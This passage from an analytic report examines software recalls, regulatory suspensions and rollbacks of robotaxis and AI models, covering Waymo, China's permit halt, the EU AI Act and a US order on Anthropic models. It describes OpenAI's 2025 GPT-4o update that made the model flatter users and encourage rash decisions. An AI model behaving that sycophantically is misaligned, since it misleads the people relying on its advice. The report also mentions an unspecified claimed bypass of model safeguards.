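Many people in the car industry dislike the word "recall" for a software update. Elon Musk called it "anachronistic" in 2023, when Tesla had to recall its driver-assistance software. Hogan evidently expected readers to misunderstand the word, since he assures them in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that "the taxis aren't going anywhere".

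The complaint has some merit. The 3,067 robotaxis that Waymo recalled were already running the corrected software, but someone who hears about the recall may assume they were taken away for repair. Recall totals are also a poor way to compare companies, because one that files a report for every error looks worse than one that corrects its errors quietly.

But the law is meant to prevent quiet correction. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition about certain Ford petrol engines. The petitioner alleges that Ford knew why the engines were failing and released a software patch that raised their idle speed, without recalling the vehicles or telling their owners. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, owners had no way of knowing that the patch concerned their safety.

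A recall brings duties that an ordinary update doesn't. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), its letter acknowledging a Waymo recall, NHTSA reminds the company that it must send copies of its recall notices within five days and file eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. Waymo must therefore report for nearly five years on a fleet it updated in two weeks. Most of those reports will contain nothing new, and NHTSA could reasonably accept shorter ones once every vehicle has the fix. But ending the follow-up early would be a mistake. NHTSA didn't open its query into Waymo's school-bus fix until eleven months after the company had filed that recall.

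Companies often add the word "voluntary". Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced a "voluntary software recall" in December 2025, as The Washington Times reported. It was voluntary in that NHTSA hadn't ordered it. Once a company has decided that a defect affects safety, however, it has no choice about filing. (Whether a manufacturer that should have recalled a product and didn't must pay for the harm is a matter for the courts.)

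The word "recall" is worth keeping because of these duties. Headline writers could avoid most of the confusion by adding whether the vehicles have stopped running.

### The school-bus recall, step by step

A US recall normally has four steps, and Waymo's school-bus recall went through them in an unusual order:

| Step | What the law requires | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect decision | The manufacturer decides whether a defect affects safety; NHTSA can also order a recall | Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December 2025 |
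| Filing | A report to NHTSA within five working days of the decision | 10 December 2025 |
| Remedy | A free repair, replacement or refund | Update installed from 5 to 17 November 2025, before the decision |
| Check | Progress reports; NHTSA can open a "recall query" if it doubts the remedy | Query opened on 6 November 2026 |

By these dates the report arrived on the sixth working day, one day late.

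*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, is Waymo's own account. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other vehicles with priority. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room, even though children might still be crossing.

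Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then went past its extended stop arm. In October, engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo reports twelve traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. It estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, as expected when they run the same software.

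Waymo's chronology leaves out the federal investigation, which NHTSA opened on 17 October 2025 because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo dates its engineers' discovery of the fault only to "October 2025", so it is unclear whether they found it before or after the investigation began.

Waymo decided to correct the software more than a month before it decided to call the correction a recall. In that time it studied how dangerous the behaviour was, and its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo was right to correct the software first, since filing paperwork does not protect a child crossing the road. But the filing deadline runs from the company's decision that the defect affects safety, so a company that quickly corrects a defect can still keep the formal account from the public for a long time by deliberating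 slowly.

An earlier recall covered 1,212 Waymo cars that could run into gates and chains across a road. According to NHTSA, the company had repaired all of them by 26 December 2024. The recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), was submitted four and a half months later, on 12 May 2025.

Signs of trouble with school buses appeared before Waymo filed the recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News. Those in the first half of November might have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the one on 1 December can't have, because by Waymo's account every car had the update by 17 November. The Texas authorities had asked the company to stop running near schools, but Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software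 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued in January 2026. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements, is examining incidents involving Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January. The bus on 14 January was on a route for children with special needs.

A sensible temporary measure would have been to keep the cars away from stopped buses, or from streets around schools at the start and end of the school day. Waymo would have lost some trips but would not have had to trust the new software. It later took a similar measure on freeways.

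### Does "most incidents came after the fix" mean that it failed?

In opening its query, NHTSA wrote that "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date". This sounds damning, but taken alone it proves very little. Some invented numbers show why:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 60 million |
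| Incidents per million miles | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Here 15 of the 25 incidents, or 60 per cent, came after the fix, although the rate per mile fell by 75 per cent. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The period after the fix has six-sevenths of the miles, so about 21 of the incidents should have come in that period if the fix had changed nothing. The probability of seeing 15 or fewer would then be about 1 in 700.

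The same incident counts could also mean that the fix had made things worse. If the cars had driven only 12 million miles after the fix, the incident rate would have risen by a quarter. At 15 million miles it would have stayed the same, so a reader who doesn't know the distance can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

Elapsed days can roughly substitute for the missing distance figures. The first known event came 44 days before the update started, and the query came 354 days after the update ended. If NHTSA's incidents cover both periods in full, the second period was eight times as long as the first. Incidents per day could then have fallen by about 87 per cent even if a bare majority of incidents happened after the fix. School holidays reduce the effective length of the second period, while growth in the fleet increases it.

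It would be better to divide the incidents by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus with its lights flashing than by miles driven, because robotaxis also drive at night and in July, when few school buses run. Waymo could probably count these encounters, since its cars record what is around them. More people may also have been looking for violations after the first news reports, which would raise the count without any change in the driving.

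NHTSA is also counting a wider range of behaviour than Waymo's recall covered. The recall report describes cars that were stopping or had stopped for a bus and then drove on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers how the system performs around stopped school buses in general and whether it can follow the laws that apply there. If a car passed a bus because it never detected it, that would count as an incident but would have a different cause from the recalled defect. The correction could therefore have fully fixed that defect while cars continued to pass buses for other reasons. This is presumably why NHTSA wants to identify what caused the later reported incidents as well as judge the remedy.

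Illegally passing a school bus is equally dangerous to a child stepping off it, whatever the cause. Even a large fall in the rate of illegal passing wouldn't settle the legal question of whether the recall fixed the defect. The recall was meant to make the cars remain stopped, and a car that drives on for the same reason as before still has the defect. The logs of each later incident can show whether that happened. The published evidence shows that the update didn't end illegal passing, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can yet tell whether it failed to correct the recalled fault or whether other faults caused the later incidents.

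The query itself is weak evidence against Waymo, because NHTSA opens such queries to find out whether a remedy works, before it has reached any conclusion. In October 2026 it opened another into a software fix for frozen rear-view cameras in Ford pickups, after five complaints from owners and further reports from Ford.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's freeway recalls give somewhat better evidence of an incomplete fix, since the same kind of failure happened again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway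 driving again.

The Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, before a remedy was finished. The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June gives little detail about the planned software improvements and "additional operational protocols", while the version of 2 July describes the completed work. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, four days before the last car was updated, though Waymo may have allowed only updated cars on the freeway.

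The next recall over closed lanes came in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. By then California had barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company had suspended freeway trips nationwide. The suspension is the remedy for now, while Waymo works on the software.

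A closed lane isn't always a construction zone, so the November defect is somewhat wider than the June one. But the three cars on 9 November entered an active construction zone, which the June software was supposed to recognise, so the June remedy was incomplete. It may still have helped, since the eleven events in the autumn were spread over forty days and a larger fleet. Nobody can calculate how much it helped without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they met.

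These counts are also hard to interpret because the events come in groups. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If several cars run the same software and meet the same row of cones, they will probably make the same mistake, so seven events may be one failure repeated seven times. The calculation with the 25 invented incidents assumed that each was independent. With grouped events, an apparent improvement could mean only that fewer cars happened to pass a badly marked closure. Counting closures as well as cars would help.

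Waymo completed the software update for the other November recall on 6 November, before filing both recalls on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision occurred. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. An update that makes cars obey hand signals more readily could also make it easier for a stranger to direct them.

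Set side by side, the five recalls show how much the word can cover:

| Filed | Problem | State of the remedy at filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates and chains | Finished more than four months earlier |
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus is stopped | Finished three weeks earlier, now under query |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim limits on driving; software in development |
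| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway driving restricted; software finished later that month |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving stopped; software in development |

Waymo's other November recall, over hand signals, belongs with the first two.

Waymo reported the flooding fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, but NHTSA replied that the report did not describe the final remedy and demanded an amended report. The exchange is a good argument for the formal procedure, because a company that has found an easy way to avoid a fault may be in no hurry to correct it, and the regulator can press it for a final remedy.

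Limits on where a car may drive are nevertheless often the best first response. They work even if the engineers have misunderstood the fault, as long as the car reliably stays within them. New software may also disrupt the car's other behavior. The school-bus and construction-zone faults both came from badly ranked priorities. In the first, a rule against blocking buses overrode the rule to stay put, and in the second, the cars sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo now has to make its cars clear the way for ambulances, as NHTSA demanded in July, without making them more likely to drive past a school bus.

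### Restricting, rolling back or retiring an AI model

A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can change it for all its users without visiting a single one of them. The idea of planning such changes as a form of incident response goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They adapted methods from computer security, and described five kinds of correction that a developer can combine:

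- Restrictions on users, such as blocking an account or a group of accounts.
- Limits on how often people can use the model, such as a maximum number of outputs per hour.
- Restrictions on what the model can do, for example by filtering its answers or reducing how much text it can take in at once.
- Bans on particular uses, especially where an error could do great harm.
- Shutdown, from removing the model from the market to destroying it.

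In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour, which makes autonomous agents built on its model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and helps other critical customers switch to fallback systems. After several months of finding the culprits and adding safeguards, it lifts the limit again.

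The exemption for emergency services works only if someone has listed those services beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues therefore put preparation before monitoring, making the correction, and recovery. They also want customers' contracts to give developers the right to make corrections. Otherwise a hospital could discover during an incident that it depends on a model that the developer may switch off, or the developer could hesitate for fear of a lawsuit.

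OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a large-scale example of software withdrawal. An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and could encourage their anger or rash decisions. By OpenAI's account, the update went out on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

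Waymo took eighteen days from deciding to correct the school-bus fault to updating the last car. OpenAI was faster partly because it went back to a version it already knew, whereas Waymo had to write and test a new one. Because the fault first appeared with the August release, Waymo could in principle have gone back to the earlier software. But that would also have removed any other improvements in the release, some of which may prevent crashes.

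The rollback couldn't undo what the model had already written to people. Someone who had quit a job or stopped taking medicine on its advice still needed to hear that the advice was bad. A notice inside the affected conversations would have reached them better than a public announcement. There was also no equivalent of NHTSA's recall procedure. OpenAI published an explanation and a longer analysis, but it chose what to disclose, and no regulator had a file on which to base a later query.

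Retiring a model entirely can anger users who depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI made the change for product reasons, not in response to an incident, but the protest shows why O'Brien and colleagues worry about dependence. If users had protested as loudly against a safety shutdown, the developer would have had to choose between keeping their goodwill and keeping the model offline. It might also have lost customers to a competitor that kept a similar model running.

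### Why published weights can't be called back

All five corrections require the developer to still control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them, change them and pass them on. OpenAI could lock the weights of its research models in July 2026 because it had never published them.

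The developer of an open-weight model can still withdraw it in the European sense, by removing the files from its own site and asking hosting companies such as Hugging Face to do the same. It can also ask cloud companies to stop offering the model. It can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it, and those who use the model for harm are the least likely to do so. Ending the licence gives the developer grounds to sue people it can identify, but none of these measures disables copies on private computers.

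Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. But Article 3 defines recall for AI systems, and the definition only works if somebody can return them or switch them off. If a model has been widely copied, the Commission could request that the provider try to recall it, and the provider could comply in full without removing most of the copies.

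That permanence also has benefits. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack, and the model's developer couldn't have switched it off halfway through. Developers should weigh this benefit against the risk before publication, because if they discover a dangerous ability a month later, they can only withdraw the model.

### How organisations respond in practice

*When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026) examines how organisations and others reportedly respond to AI incidents. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. They used a language model to extract the responses from one media article per entry, and could classify 6,893 entries.

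They started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled at MIT, and found that it lacked places for much of what the articles described. They added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

An entry could receive several labels. The new categories account for a large share of them in each collection:

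| Collection | All labels | Labels in the new categories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | 4,218 | 1,556 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | 1,670 | 37.1% |
| OECD monitor | 15,276 | 6,403 | 41.9% |

Depending on the collection, between 76.9 and 80.5 per cent of the classified entries have at least one label from the new categories. Lists of good practice written before an incident evidently miss a lot of what happens afterwards. Counting denial as a kind of response is also useful. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that it can prolong harm by delaying the information that regulators and courts need to act.

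The figures don't show how often responses work. The study records what articles reported without checking whether companies did what they announced, so a promised repair can be labelled in the same way as a completed one. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this and leave effectiveness to later research. The shares also can't be read as shares of all AI incidents, because journalists write about some failures and ignore others, and the same event may appear in more than one collection.

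Basing each entry on a single article is a particular problem for recalls. An article from autumn 2024 about a Waymo hitting a gate couldn't have mentioned the recall that the company filed in May 2025. In the school bus case, an article from December 2025 would report that the fix was complete, and only one from November 2026 would add that the regulator was asking whether it had worked.

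## Suspension by a regulator and return to service

A recall starts from a defect, which can take months to find. If an authority thinks people are in danger now, it can order a suspension, which requires a system or its operator to temporarily stop all or part of its activity. The authority needs good reason to believe that continued operation is too dangerous, but it doesn't need to have identified the defect, and the order can take effect the same day. A suspension usually restricts only the permission to run the machines, so any fault in them still has to be repaired, for example through a recall.

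News reports also use "suspension" for a company's own decision to stop. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had "temporarily suspended" freeway trips in several cities, a day after it stopped all service in four others because of extreme weather. A company that stops voluntarily can usually resume when it chooses, whereas after an official suspension it must first convince a regulator.

### California's freeway order

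On 11 November 2026 the California DMV restricted two of Waymo's permits, one for its public service and one for testing without a driver. The restrictions barred the cars from every freeway in the state but let them keep operating on other streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working.

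It cited two recent events. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars deliberately slow everyone behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

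Potter dates the events to 5 and 6 November. But Waymo's recall documents date three entries into a construction zone to 9 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places both events in the previous week. If 9 November is correct, the DMV acted within two days, and Waymo filed its recall ten days after the event.

Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The first claim is true but doesn't answer the DMV, which had cited a hazard, not an injury. The second is hard to accept after the 13 construction-zone cases in April and May, which Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) mentions, and 11 more closed-lane events in the autumn. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets while it reviewed their performance.

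The DMV also pointed out that it had imposed restrictions after the Bay Area entries of 18 May, and that Waymo had taken corrective action. That history matters more than either November event because, when a correction has failed once, a regulator has good reason to stop the activity before hearing about the next correction.

The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect. The delay endangered nobody in California, since the cars were already off the freeways there. Officials in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where cars running the same software also drove on freeways, would have benefited from learning of the order sooner, unless the DMV told them privately.

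### China's halt on new permits

After the Wuhan outage, Chinese regulators stopped issuing permits for self-driving cars. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report, reports that companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Services that already had permits kept running, except Baidu's in Wuhan, which the authorities suspended separately while they investigated.

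The regulators published no order. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. The report is credible because companies began to announce new permits in July after a gap of about three months.

The halt has ended. An industry-wide safety review finished in late June, and regulators gradually began issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits allowed Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving systems, to run trials in Shenzhen. In October, China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported a licence for the carmaker Xpeng to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. Monika (2026), in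 *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, reported another new permit on 1 December.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside the United States or abroad, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. RedState, a conservative news site drawing on Axios and Anthropic, reports in *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and that Anthropic announced its compliance within hours.

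The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic can't check the nationality of its users at scale, so it had to withdraw the models worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

The department used a type of letter that tells an exporter it needs a licence. Such letters are an established tool and aren't published, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lawfare describes the letter as the first use of export controls to control access to an AI model. California suspended a permission that Waymo already held, whereas Anthropic had needed no permission until the department created the requirement on Friday afternoon, leaving the company without a licence.

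It's doubtful that access to a model counts as an export. Someone in Lyon who types a question into a model running in Virginia receives only the model's answer. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the department's view novel. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the department's own export bureau has said that potential access to outputs that don't exist yet isn't a release. The essay also finds at least one other legal ground unlikely, because the government had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

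The three orders differ in almost every respect:

| | California DMV | Chinese regulators | US Commerce Department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | Repeated entries into construction zones | Mass stoppage in Wuhan | Claim that someone had got past a model's safeguards |
| What had to stop | Waymo's driverless cars on freeways | New permits for all companies | Access by foreign nationals to two models |
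| What could continue | Waymo's service on other streets | Existing services outside Wuhan | Access by Americans, though only on paper |
| Length | In force since 11 November, no end date | About three months | 19 days |
| Publication | Six days later | None | None by the department at the time |

California's order is the easiest to defend because it stopped the activity that had caused the problem. The Commerce Department may have had good reasons for acting, but it gave outsiders no standard for judging them.

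### What European authorities can order

The EU AI Act gives national authorities and the European Commission different powers. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it examines the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline the authority sets, at most 15 working days away. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market.

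An authority can also demand measures when a high-risk system meets every requirement but is still dangerous. It can act more directly on tests in real-world conditions, by suspending or ending them. A developer whose robot knocks someone down during a trial may therefore lose permission faster than one whose robot is already on sale.

These national powers will matter little for most high-risk systems until the requirements for those systems apply, because an authority can hardly find a breach before then. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

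The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

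This procedure is slower than the Commerce Department's letter, but it gives the provider a chance to point out that a narrow order would in practice cut off everyone's access. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, the Commission would depend largely on the provider's willingness to act before the paperwork was complete.

### Does suspension protect the public?

The argument that it does depends on five claims, any of which can fail:

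| What has to be true | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The system is likely to hurt someone before a correction is ready | The events behind the order were a coincidence, or the developer has already fixed the cause |
| The order covers the dangerous activity | It's so narrow that the danger continues, or so broad that it stops safe activities as well |
| The system can stop without doing new harm | Cars halt in traffic, or a hospital loses a model it relies on |
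| What people use instead is less dangerous | Passengers switch to drivers who crash more often |
| The order ends when the danger does | The authority accepts weak evidence, or keeps the order in force for other reasons |

California's order does well on most of these criteria. Cars had kept entering closed lanes through the autumn despite new software, so another entry was likely within weeks. Freeway driving was easy to stop because a car that can drive on ordinary streets can plan a route that avoids freeways. The order also did not restrict the part of the service in which the DMV had found no imminent hazard.

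The freeway ban covered more than construction zones, since most freeway miles have none. A narrower ban, limited to active closures, would have depended on the cars recognising a closure, which they had failed to do.

The Commerce Department's order is harder to assess. It may have kept a dangerous ability from people who would have misused it. But the ban applied to foreign nationals, so it prevented misuse by Americans only because Anthropic had to shut everyone out. Customers who had done nothing wrong also lost access. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could disable their access (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

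### If robotaxis crash less than people do

Waymo can object that taking its cars off the road puts passengers in more dangerous ones. According to Potter, the company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Suppose the 82 per cent figure holds on freeways, and a ban moves 500,000 miles of freeway travel a week from Waymo cars to human drivers, who have 0.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles. Humans would then have 0.2 injury crashes a week on those miles and Waymo's cars 0.036, so the ban would cause about one extra injury crash every six weeks.

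That is a serious argument, but it depends on applying an average over all driving to freeways. Some invented numbers show how an average can mislead:

| | Ordinary streets | Freeways | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven by the fleet | 95 million | 5 million | 100 million |
| Injury crashes expected of human drivers | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| Injury crashes of the fleet | 15 | 4 | 19 |

Overall, this fleet has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but on freeways it has twice as many, with four crashes where human drivers would be expected to have two. The difference could be bad luck, since a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have four or more crashes about one time in seven. The freeway figures would therefore not show whether the fleet is less safe than human drivers there, and a regulator who waited for conclusive crash statistics would have to let the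 cars drive for years.

Waymo's researchers have published a peer-reviewed comparison of the company's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles on surface streets. It ended in January 2025, ten months before Waymo offered freeway trips to the public. The comparison is good evidence about city driving, but the DMV can't learn much from it about closed freeway lanes.

Critics also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, and that a sober taxi driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Philip Koopman has long argued that low rates of lesser crashes don't establish a low rate of deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. Waymo also chooses which comparisons to publish,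 but federal rules require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check part of its count.

None of the cars in the Burlingame closure hit anything, so they don't count toward any crash rate. A car could repeatedly drive past workers in a closed lane, and its crash record would not reflect the danger until it hit someone. Waymo's figures are therefore a strong argument against suspending its whole fleet, but a weak one against the freeway order.

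### Companies that did nothing wrong

Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, had no part in the Wuhan outage, but the permit halt stopped them from adding cars or entering new cities. Their shares fell by about 2 per cent on the day of the Bloomberg report, while Baidu's fell by up to 3.9 per cent. The two companies have reason to call the halt unfair, since nobody stops other airlines from buying aircraft when one airline has an accident because of its own bad maintenance.

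Aviation regulators would stop all airlines if they might all have the same faulty engine. After the Wuhan outage, regulators didn't know whether other companies' cars would also stop in the middle lane when they lost their servers. Allowing fleets to grow before finding out would have made a second outage worse. The halt on growth was also fairly mild, since Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services, while Baidu lost its Wuhan service altogether.

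The length of the suspension is harder to justify. Regulators could have asked all the companies how their cars react to a lost connection, had them demonstrate it on a closed road, and given permits back to those that passed. A careful company would then have waited only a few weeks for its permit. Because the cause was still undisclosed, rivals couldn't show that their cars were free of the fault.

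Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether safety is the reason for a halt. The Star reports that in late 2024 Chinese regulators froze approvals for several months to calm people in Wuhan who feared that Baidu's robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. That may be a legitimate aim, but fixing software won't achieve it, so a company needs to know the reason for a halt before it can respond.

Anthropic's case raises the same suspicion more strongly. By June 2026 the company was already fighting the Trump administration in court. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, also points out that a recent executive order had ruled out compulsory approval for such models, and describes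 the June directive as a form of compulsory approval. The earlier dispute doesn't prove that the department acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

### Getting permission back

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the roads they were designed for. The DMV judges that evidence and can keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies. The DMV has not announced a timetable or the standard that the evidence must meet.

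A pass mark would help both the DMV and Waymo. Suppose the DMV wanted to be fairly sure that a car fails at fewer than one closure in a hundred. A car that fails at exactly one in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 closures without an error, so 300 clean passes in a row would be reasonable evidence. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 clean passes in a row. Each pass would have to be at a different closure.

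Waymo can collect such evidence with little danger to road workers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Every time the specialist has to take over at a closure, the test has found a failure. The DMV should ask Waymo to report every such takeover, because otherwise Waymo decides which ones count.

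California also divides the judgement between two agencies. The DMV decides where the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission approves Waymo's plan for keeping passengers safe. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a new version of that plan for a larger service area and another vehicle model, both of which the DMV had already accepted. In other states, Waymo stopped using freeways by its own choice, so its cars could return to freeways in Phoenix while California still considers the same software too dangerous.

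China brought robotaxis back in stages. The first new permits covered only tests, and each city had to carry out its own safety evaluation, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026). From early July, residents of Wuhan filmed Baidu's cars on the streets again, some with safety drivers. China introduced mandatory safety standards for automated driving in August, and Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in October, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). A staged return limits the damage if the authority has misjudged the evidence, provided that somebody reviews the results of each stage before allowing the next.

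The Commerce Department also restored access in steps. About two weeks after its order, it let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and this permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Both models were generally available again on 1 July. The quoted wording doesn't explain which safeguards were missing on 12 June, so other developers can't learn how to avoid a similar order from it. By October, a Lawfare analysis was describing the government's wider arrangements for new models as a de facto licensing system.

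A company can challenge a suspension, but the procedure depends on which regulator imposed it. In California, the company can ask a court to review the DMV's decision. European authorities must normally hear a company before they act against its product, with at least ten working days to respond, but in an urgent case they can act first and hear it afterwards. If another EU country or the Commission objects to a national measure within three months, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Companies have fewer options under American export law, which exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary procedure for court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the constitution.

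Most of these orders end before a court would normally reach a final judgment. Anthropic, for example, had its models back after 19 days. A hearing within about a week, before an official who did not write the order, would be more useful to a suspended company. The order could stay in force until the hearing so that road workers would not bear the risk in the meantime.

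## Liability for harm done during the response

Suspending a machine may prevent further injuries, but it does not compensate anyone already hurt. Compensation depends on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. In an incident, the first failure can cause harm, as when a delivery robot hits a cyclist. The response can also cause harm, for example if an employee then reverses the robot remotely and breaks the cyclist's ankle, which is trapped underneath. So can delay, if the ankle would have healed had somebody lifted the robot off ten minutes earlier.

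A company can be blameless for the first failure and still owe a great deal for the other two. The best-documented example is the accident that ended the robotaxi business of Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

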